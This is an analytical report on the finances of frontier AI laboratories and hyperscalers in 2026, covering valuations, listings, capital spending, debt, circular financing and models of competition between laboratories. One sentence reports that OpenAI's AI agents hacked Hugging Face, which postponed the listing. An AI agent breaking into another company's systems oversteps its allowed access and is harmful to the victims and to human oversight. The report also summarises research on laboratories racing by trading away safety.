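Investors have become more reluctant to fund OpenAI. In September 2026 it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that by 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join. OpenAI had already raised $122 billion that year, and its earlier rounds since the launch of ChatGPT had usually exceeded their targets.

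Some investors thought the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic were too close together. OpenAI was asking for 25 times its $50 billion run rate, a higher multiple than Anthropic received at its listing, although Anthropic had grown much faster over the past year and had nearly broken even. Exame puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion including pay in shares, which the $10.9 billion reported elsewhere probably leaves out. In response to investors' concerns, OpenAI said its run rate had risen by more than 70 percent in the third quarter and told them to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026.

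OpenAI filed for a listing in June and planned to complete it in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027. WGCU reports that Altman postponed it after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. This is a balancing loop in the investors' route, because agents that can break into another company's systems are more capable than their predecessors, and that capability delayed OpenAI's access to capital.

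SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already gone public on 12 June. It listed at $135 a share, raised $75 billion and reached a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 by mid-November. Its share price is a less direct measure of confidence in AI than Anthropic's, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

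### When a high price can be rational

A laboratory that will probably fail can still be a good investment if its backers can stop paying when they see it failing. Suppose $10 billion of research has a 20 percent chance of success, and after a success investors can spend another $50 billion to build a business worth $200 billion. The initial $10 billion buys a one-in-five chance of gaining $150 billion, which is worth $30 billion on average. If investors had to commit all $60 billion at the start, they would lose $20 billion on average. Economists call the right to continue or stop a real option, and it is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain.

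Eduardo Schwartz and Mark Moon applied this reasoning to Amazon in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (2000). They found that a very high share price could be rational despite a real risk of bankruptcy, if revenue growth was fast and variable enough. But small changes in the assumptions greatly altered the value they calculated, so an investor can use the method to justify almost any price. The method also fits Anthropic less well than it once did, because a laboratory that promises to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute regardless of use gives up much of its freedom to stop.

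Investors may also expect one or two laboratories to take most of the market. Hendrik Bessembinder's *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) found that the best-performing 4 percent of listed American companies accounted for all of the stock market's net gain over Treasury bills since 1926. When returns are that concentrated, missing the winner can cost an investor more than backing several losers. Business spending on AI is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates partly from survey data that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through programming interfaces, and OpenAI 31 percent.

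But a lead can disappear quickly, as OpenAI's did among business customers between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. If one of them will take the whole market and the other will be worthless, the winner has to be worth $2.75 trillion today to justify both valuations, even if Google, Meta and Chinese laboratories have no chance of winning. If several companies survive instead, they will compete on price, and the profits that justify the valuations may go to their customers.

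Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer an explanation for why shares in new technologies rise and then crash even when investors make no mistakes. Part of their explanation is that uncertainty about growth raises a company's value. A profit that grows 20 percent a year for 15 years becomes about 15 times as large. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the profit becomes about 28 times as large on average, because the faster rate adds far more than the slower rate takes away. As investors learn the true rate, this extra value disappears, and the price falls sharply if growth turns out to be slow.

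Their *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds that the kind of risk changes as a technology spreads. While only a few companies depend on the technology, its failure would hurt only them, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, failure would hurt nearly everything investors own, so they demand a higher return for holding shares in the technology. For example, if a company's profits grow 5 percent a year forever and investors require a return of 9 percent, its shares are worth 25 times its yearly profit. If they require 11 percent, the shares are worth about 17 times its yearly profit, a third less, even though expected profits are the same.

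Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with the model in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000. In the model, nobody can predict the crash, though it is obvious afterwards. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds owned many technology shares during the boom and sold individual ones before their prices fell. This is a reason to doubt the model, because it suggests that some professionals knew the shares were overpriced and held them to profit while prices rose. The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares fits either account, because a rise in the return that investors demand and a loss of belief in future profits have the same effect on share prices.

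### Prices that change the company they value

The investor George Soros argued in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) that share prices can alter the businesses they are meant to reflect. One of his examples was the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a conglomerate whose shares sell for 30 times its earnings issues new shares to buy a company with the same earnings, priced at 10 times earnings. Total earnings double but the number of shares rises by only a third, so earnings per share rise by half, even though neither business has improved. Investors who mistake the rise for growth keep the share price high, which helps the conglomerate pay for its next purchase. This continues until it runs out of large enough companies to buy or investors lose faith.

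A laboratory with a high share price can sell shares to buy compute and train better models, which may earn the profits that investors had assumed. There is good evidence that share prices affect investment. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler compared American companies by how much they relied on selling shares to fund investment. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

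But the new money can make up for only so much overpricing. Anthropic raised about $105 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the company would have been worth $1.3 trillion without that money, the investment has to add $200 billion of value to justify the price, or about $1.90 for each dollar raised. If the company would have been worth only $750 billion, each dollar has to add more than $7. A successful laboratory might achieve the first return, but the second would require extraordinary returns on chips that every rival can also buy. A high valuation can help in other ways, such as by attracting researchers and reassuring lenders, though those effects are harder to measure.

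Soros's theory is hard to test because he gives no rule for when a self-reinforcing rise will turn into a fall, so almost any history of prices fits it. Share prices may also rise because investors expect profits that would have come anyway, in which case the investment that follows is not evidence of a feedback loop.

### What a bubble can leave behind

Investors who lose their money may still pay for something that others use later. Carlota Perez describes this pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Speculators overbuild the infrastructure of a new technology, a crash follows, and businesses then spend decades putting it to productive use. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders but left lines that stayed in use. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could fill, and after the crash internet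 companies bought capacity cheaply.

A boom may also finance experiments that cautious investors would refuse. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), found that American start-ups first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did had higher valuations and their patents received more citations. Investors had apparently put more money into riskier ideas, some of which were very good.

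Chips lose their value much faster than railway lines or fibre. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, chips left idle for three years after a crash would compete with new ones that do 3.3 times as much for the same money. Buildings, grid connections, power plants and the research methods laboratories had discovered would last longer. Perez's argument is therefore some reason to expect AI progress to continue after a crash, at a slower pace, but no reason for investors to buy at the market's peak, since other people would receive most of the benefit.

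### What a listing changes

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly accounts, which its auditor reviews less thoroughly than the annual ones. Investors who had relied on leaks and run rates can now see how compute costs and commitments change each quarter. This could make funding respond faster to both good and bad results, because a single bad quarter can lower the price at which Anthropic next sells shares.

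The listing should also make capital cheaper, because investors usually accept a lower return on shares they can sell on any trading day. Before the listing, Anthropic had agreed terms that let it pay Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of convertible notes. UA.News reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and that Broadcom may then convert them into shares at 85 percent of the market price. At that discount, $1 billion of notes would become shares worth about $1.18 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. Anthropic says money from the listing could give it more choice over equipment and financing.

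From 21 December, funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index will have to buy Anthropic's shares. They will buy them from other shareholders, so none of the money will go to Anthropic. Anthropic will benefit only if their demand raises the share price before it next sells shares.

Anthropic's outside shareholders will have little formal power. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) treated founder control as one of the main unknowns in valuing the company. The prospectus shows that the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, although thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)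 suggested that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure new systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message that Hindustan Times reported. His voting power makes it hard for shareholders to force him to break that promise.

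Anthropic's compute contracts may discourage a pause more than its shareholders do. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and it probably has to pay much of that whether or not it trains anything. It could soften the effect of a pause by using the spare compute to serve customers, who already want more than it can supply. But it earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so if rivals kept releasing better ones, it would lose customers during a long pause while still having to pay for the compute. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, a condition that Amodei's promise did not include.

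## Spending by large technology companies, supplier deals and debt

Hyperscalers usually pay up front for the data centres that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total before its listing. Hyperscalers can also borrow at lower interest rates than laboratories, because they have profitable businesses to repay the debt from. If a laboratory fails, the hyperscaler can rent the machines to someone else.

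In the third quarter of 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). The rest went to specialised AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Hyperscalers also rent some of their capacity from outside suppliers, so they probably fund more than 56 percent of these purchases.

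### From past profits to borrowing and share sales

Until 2025, the largest hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of what they earned. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, according to their annual accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026) puts their 2025 total at $410 billion. They now plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

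Some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more machines. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to costlier memory and other components. Some of the money also has little to do with AI models. Amazon's planned $220 billion in spending includes robots and satellites, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

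| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $207.3 billion | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

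Amazon's quarterly figures in the table come from the Financial Times via Finance.ua. Other published totals for the quarter are closer to $203 billion, mainly because they leave out finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, and its total including leases was $45.2 billion. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Microsoft also pays for some equipment in a different quarter from when it arrives. Meta (2026) includes lease payments in its $34.9 billion; without them, the figure is $33.9 billion. Amazon's $77.3 billion of purchases probably becomes $75.8 billion after it deducts incentives and sale proceeds.

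On a cash basis, the four companies spent $202 billion. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which draws on regulatory filings, counts $230.4 billion for five companies. That is consistent with the $202 billion and would leave about $28 billion for Oracle, the fifth company. The $207 billion better measures how much equipment the four added, while the $202 billion better measures how much cash they paid.

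Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. For the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion, even though its operations generated 29 percent more cash than a year earlier. The five companies' combined free cash flow fell from $143.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to negative $14 billion in the same period of 2026. They saved some money by cutting share buybacks by 83 percent.

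They also issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24 (2026). This was far more than they needed to cover the deficit and the $50.6 billion they paid to shareholders. Some of it probably replaced older bonds, and some went into reserves for later spending. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reported that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet is borrowing because it can do so easily now, rather than to cover immediate expenses.

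Alphabet and Meta plan to raise $85 billion and $95 billion respectively by selling shares, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Meta's board has approved a new class of non-voting shares, which would let the company raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's sale. All three sell chips or chip designs to big data-centre builders, so some of their money could come back to them as orders.

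Spending will rise again in 2027 if the companies follow their plans. Alphabet plans a significant increase, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and Meta expects to keep investing "aggressively", though neither has given a figure. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion and exceed their operating cash by about $163 billion. Nvidia's Colette Kress forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in a high forecast. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres, almost four times what it raised at its listing, and most of the money will have to come from outside investors and lenders.

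### Microsoft and OpenAI, entry by entry

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys from the supplier. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is the best-known case. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gives the size of Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog (contracted revenue for services it hasn't yet delivered).

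| Event | Effect on Microsoft | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests more than $13 billion | Exchanges cash for a stake in OpenAI | Receives cash and gives up part of the company |
| OpenAI promises to buy cloud services | Adds about $280 billion to its backlog, but no revenue yet | Takes on a commitment, but no cost yet |
| OpenAI uses the services | Books revenue | Books a cost |
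| OpenAI's finances change | Gains or loses net income through its stake | Can raise more, or less, for the same stake |

OpenAI's $280 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud is 45 percent of the $625 billion backlog that Microsoft reported in spring 2026. Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI would cover less than 5 percent of that commitment, so little of the deal could be Microsoft's own money returning to it. The larger risk is that OpenAI has to find the rest elsewhere. It expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, an eighth of what it has promised Microsoft alone.

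When Microsoft and OpenAI sign a cloud contract, both companies' valuations can rise immediately, because Microsoft's shareholders see more future orders and OpenAI's investors see a secure supply of compute. No one outside the companies can measure either effect, and Microsoft doesn't publish how much it has earned from OpenAI's use of its cloud. It does publish the effect of its OpenAI stake on profit, which is now small. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the stake added $0.2 billion to net income in the third quarter of 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier.

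Amazon's stake in Anthropic has had a much larger effect. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on it in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, it reported other income of $53.4 billion, most of it from Anthropic, and net income of $62.6 billion. Amazon could spend hardly any of that gain on chips, and its free cash flow over the twelve months to June was negative $7.6 billion.

Such gains can also reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies in the third quarter, partly because its SpaceX shares fell. A fall in one AI company's value can therefore make its suppliers look less profitable when they want to borrow.

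### When circular money creates capacity

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on that company's compute. Supplying the compute costs the cloud company $6 billion. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, but in effect it has spent $6 billion on machines, power and staff in exchange for shares in the laboratory.

A laboratory can train a model on compute funded by circular financing just as it can on any other compute. If customers pay for that model, the deal has worked like any other investment. It has also sped up the feedback loop between funding and capability, because the laboratory might otherwise have had to wait for its own revenue to grow.

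Shareholders can overvalue the cloud company if they mistake the sale for independent demand. If they value the company at 25 times its profit, the extra $4 billion in profit adds $100 billion to its value. They are then assuming the same sale every year, but the company has to invest another $10 billion each time to get it.

In longer chains of deals, the same money can be counted twice. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion financing in February 2026. If OpenAI paid $10 billion of Nvidia's money to a cloud company, which then spent $7 billion of it on Nvidia chips, the cloud company and Nvidia would report a total of $17 billion in revenue, though only $10 billion entered the chain, all of it from Nvidia. Adding the cloud company's backlog to Nvidia's orders exaggerates demand in the same way.

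Losses also spread along these chains. IDC describes one in which Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave supplies Oracle, and Oracle has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have less money for CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would order fewer chips. Nvidia would then lose sales, as a supplier that only sold chips would, but its shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave would also fall in value.

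IDC thinks outsiders can't separate circular revenue from other revenue, and suggests watching what businesses pay for AI software instead. That signal is better but imperfect, because some buyers are start-ups spending their investors' money.

### The same shortfall with and without debt

Debt makes it more damaging when an investment earns less than expected. For example, two companies might each build a $10 billion data centre that will be useful for five years, and each expect $4 billion of revenue and $1 billion of running costs a year. One pays with its own cash. The other puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7 percent, repaid in five equal instalments.

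| | Paid in cash | Mostly borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Own money at risk | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly payment to lenders | None | $1.95 billion |
| Left each year if revenue is as expected | $3 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Gain over five years | 50% | 162% |
| Left each year if revenue is 30% lower | $1.8 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| Result | Loses 10% of its money | Loses all its money and can't fully repay its lenders |

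The company that paid in cash has made a poor investment, but it still takes in $1.8 billion a year and can build again. The borrower has to find more money or default. If it defaults, its lenders might sell the data centre to a new owner who paid less for the machines and can rent them out cheaply. So a debt crisis would stop new construction well before it reduced the compute already in use.

Amazon is much closer to the company that paid in cash. Its quarterly interest costs more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), but that was only about 6 percent of its operating profit. Oracle and CoreWeave are less able to absorb a setback. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle in June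 to one notch above junk, the grade for risky borrowers.

In July, the rating agency Moody's warned that capex plans could "threaten credit quality" at Oracle, CoreWeave and the four largest hyperscalers. It estimated the six companies' direct debt at about $460 billion. Five of them generated more cash than that in nine months, so the debt is modest for the group as a whole, and Moody's considered the four largest hyperscalers' balance sheets very strong. But direct debt is only part of what the companies owe. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts big technology companies' future obligations, many of them for data centres, in the trillions of dollars.

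By October, lenders and investors were charging more for the risk. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record, and CoreWeave came under financial stress, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

### The share-price fall of October 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after they reported their third-quarter results. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of that, falling 13 percent in one day, and Amazon lost almost $200 billion. The market value of Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, hardly changed.

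Heavy spending on AI was only one reason for the fall. Amazon gave a cautious sales forecast for the holiday season. Alphabet's search revenue grew by 12 percent, down from 17 percent in the second quarter and 19 percent in the first. The slowdown was larger than expected, and Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed it to growing use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine in which Google is still testing advertisements. This is a balancing loop inside a single company, because profits from search pay for data centres that run a product that slows the growth of search.

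An earlier fall of similar size did not reduce spending. In February 2026, the same four companies lost $950 billion in market value after announcing their spending plans for the year, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta then raised their combined plans from about $505 billion to $560 billion. The Decoder argues that these companies find it hard to cut spending because a cut would signal lost confidence in the AI profits already built into their share prices.

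Share prices matter more now that Alphabet and Meta plan to sell shares. After a 13 percent fall in its share price, Alphabet has to issue 15 percent more shares to raise the same $85 billion. That alone wouldn't stop it from building data centres, but it makes each one more expensive for existing shareholders.

In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The surveyed managers also made the largest monthly cut in their technology holdings since 2006. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

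The 52 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. A manager who gives each of five hyperscalers an independent 14 percent chance of cutting should expect at least one cut, because the chance of that is 53 percent, but would still expect most of them to carry on. The survey is good evidence of what investors want but much weaker evidence of what executives will do.

### Who has cut so far

None of the four companies had announced a deliberate spending cut by mid-November. Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans for 2026, and Meta raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft's expected total fell from $175 billion to about $170 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Microsoft had spent less than it planned in the third quarter, which a company executive, speaking to CNA, blamed on outside suppliers delivering capacity late. If so, Microsoft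 will spend the money later, and its plans to build haven't changed.

Of the five companies, Oracle has gone furthest in restraining its spending. It expects capex to peak in this fiscal year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. These plans limit future growth and don't yet cut spending, but Oracle's lenders also have more reason to worry than those of the other four.

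Meta briefly looked like it might cut its spending. In July, Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* reported that Meta was developing a business to rent out its computing capacity. Zuckerberg had said in May that this would be an option if Meta ever felt it had built too much. By October, Meta was telling investors that its new AI app, Muse, needed an enormous amount of compute, and Amazon listed Meta among the customers that had signed new cloud agreements. Signing such an agreement suggests that Meta did not have many idle chips.

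### The case that demand is keeping up

Hyperscalers tell their critics that they can't build fast enough. Microsoft said in the spring that it expected to be short of capacity through at least the end of 2026. Alphabet has been renting capacity from other cloud companies at higher cost, as S&P Global (2026) noted in July. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 103 percent at Google Cloud, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent at Amazon Web Services.

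Those three businesses together took in $110 billion, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Over the same period, the four companies' quarterly capex rose by $94 billion. That gap, which sceptics can cite, compares revenue from machines already running with the price of machines that will earn money for years.

Comparing the new revenue with the previous year's spending is fairer. An extra $39 billion a quarter is about $158 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $339 billion on capex in 2025, so each dollar corresponded to about 47 cents of new yearly cloud revenue. If running costs took half of that revenue, the companies would recover their spending in a little over four years, not counting interest. That would be tolerable for chips that last five years and good for buildings that last 20.

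This estimate is generous, because some of the growth had nothing to do with AI or came from machines bought in other years, and Google's figure includes chips it sells outright. But it leaves out the gains from data centres that improve a company's own products. Meta, for example, sells hardly any cloud services but says AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue.

Profits also support the hyperscalers' case. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, and Amazon Web Services earned $17.8 billion. Both figures account for depreciation on equipment in use, but not on equipment still on order or waiting for power, so margins could fall once that equipment is switched on.

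Full data centres are evidence that customers will pay today's prices, but little evidence of where they get the money. Anthropic's commitments to Google would make up a fifth of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog if Google counts all of them, and OpenAI accounted for almost half of Microsoft's backlog in the spring. Much of the demand therefore depends on two laboratories that still need outside capital to meet their commitments.

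Other customers' spending plans have been steadier. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 percent expected to raise it. But they answered before the October sell-off, and an IDC survey found that few organisations could report measurable financial results from AI. These customers' budgets, like the hyperscalers', depend partly on returns they expect later.

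Hyperscalers could also change their spending plans faster than they could a year ago. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived assets, mainly chips. A year earlier, the share was half. Chips start generating revenue soon after they arrive, which suits a company with customers waiting. But they wear out or become obsolete within years, and ordering fewer next quarter is easier than abandoning a half-finished building.

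## Competition between laboratories

A hyperscaler that orders fewer chips leaves more for its rivals, and executives say this worries them more than waste does. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting in AI was far greater for the company than the risk of overinvesting. Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but building too slowly could leave Meta poorly positioned in the most important technology of the time.

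Both men were defending large budgets, so their statements are weak evidence that rivals caused the spending. Their companies also had ordinary reasons to build, such as serving cloud customers and improving advertising. A useful starting point is a model in which rivalry is the only reason to spend.

### How much rivals spend on one prize

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard contest model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). In it, several companies compete for a prize worth V. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend S, its expected profit is Vx/(x + S) − x.

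The company should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when VS/(x + S)² = 1. With n equal rivals, S is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx, so the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each company therefore spends **V(n − 1)/n²**, and all of them together spend **V(n − 1)/n**. For a prize of $1 trillion:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
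|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

Laboratories spend in proportion to the perceived size of the prize. If one laboratory's new model convinces the whole field that the prize is 10 percent larger, every laboratory spends 10 percent more, including those that have just fallen behind.

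In the model, a company gains by following its rivals' spending upwards only while their combined spending is less than a quarter of the prize. Above that level, it does best to cut its own spending when they raise theirs. If two companies are each spending $250 billion and one goes up to $360 billion, the other's best reply is to cut slightly, to $240 billion, because each dollar now buys a smaller chance of winning. The effect is stronger with five companies. If four of them raise their combined spending from $640 billion to $810 billion, the fifth does best to cut from $160 billion to $90 billion. An arms race, in which each increase provokes another, needs something more, such as a new belief about the size of the prize.

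Real AI spending also differs from the model because a data centre keeps some value even if its owner loses. The four largest hyperscalers' capex for 2025 and 2026 is about $1.14 trillion. If all of that were stakes in a contest between four equals, it would imply a prize of about $1.5 trillion. If each company can recover half its outlay by renting out the machines, a dollar of spending costs it 50 cents, and the same budgets imply a prize of about $760 billion. Spending may also do little to improve a company's odds, which would raise the implied prize. If doubling its budget multiplied a company's odds against a rival by only 1.4 instead of 2, every company in the model would spend half as much for the same prize.

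### Close rivals and distant ones

Tullock's contest happens once, while laboratories can see who is ahead and adjust. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race with many steps, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. A follower far behind has little chance of winning, so it saves its money, and the leader can then reduce its effort too. A laboratory's advance can therefore increase spending if it catches up with the leader, but may lead its rivals to give up if it pulls far ahead.

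*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, compared profit margins with patents among British companies between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. Companies that are level with each other innovate to escape the competition, but a company that is behind gains little from catching up if fierce competition will then take away its profit. Later work on American companies by Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the relationship may depend on the country and the industry. Neither dataset includes anything like a frontier laboratory, whose investors pay for years of losses.

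Laboratories can also gain speed by doing less to make their systems safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. Suppose full safety lowers a team's capability by one unit and the leader is 0.3 units ahead. If the follower thinks the leader's success would be as bad as a disaster, it will give up all its own safety to win, so the leader can keep only 30 percent of full safety without being overtaken. If the follower values the leader's success half as much as its own, the leader can keep 60 percent. In their model, additional teams usually raise the risk, and so does better information about who is ahead, because a team that knows the race is close can see how much safety it must give up to win.

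The model has some support from outside AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. One company's failure can't show how often competition has this effect. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He couldn't compare them with a laboratory that had no competitors, so his accusation can't show whether competition is the cause.

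Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, likes the method but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name a safety practice whether or not it influenced them. He also argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as well as to copy its practices. A laboratory in second place could set the same example.

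### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

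Harris and Vickers's model predicts that laboratories this close together will spend heavily to get ahead. Progress did speed up after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. But the new method is an obvious explanation for the difference, and the index can't show how much of the money or effort that went into the method came from rivalry.

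Some of the 17 changes may not involve rival laboratories, because the count is of models, not laboratories. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, for example, o1 follows another OpenAI model, o1-mini. Other changes fall within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 with a score of 144.6 against 142.7, but their 90 percent confidence intervals overlap.

The lead can change often even if laboratories don't react to each other. For example, if four laboratories each released a better model every six months, on evenly spaced dates, the lead would change every six and a half weeks.

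Cases in which a laboratory changed its plans are better evidence. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would build its o3 model into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. Google took the lead at the end of March. On 4 April Altman announced a change of plan, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, regaining the lead after 16 days. Altman said that combining the models had proved harder than expected, but competition could also have influenced the decision.

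OpenAI's "code red" of late 2025 is a clearer case, because Altman moved staff to ChatGPT after Gemini 3 had impressed users. According to *AI Roundup 147*, Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after ChatGPT came out. These cases show that a rival's success can change a laboratory's priorities within days. They don't show whether the laboratory then makes more progress overall or only releases finished work sooner. An earlier release improves the next model only if the laboratory learns or earns something from it.

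### Bidding for researchers

A laboratory can hire a researcher from a rival within weeks by making a better offer, whereas building a data centre takes years. In June 2025 Altman said on the *Uncapped* podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that such terms applied only to a few senior roles. The New York Times reported that Meta persuaded one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, to join by doubling its offer to about $250 million over four years. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 3,600 H100s for four years.

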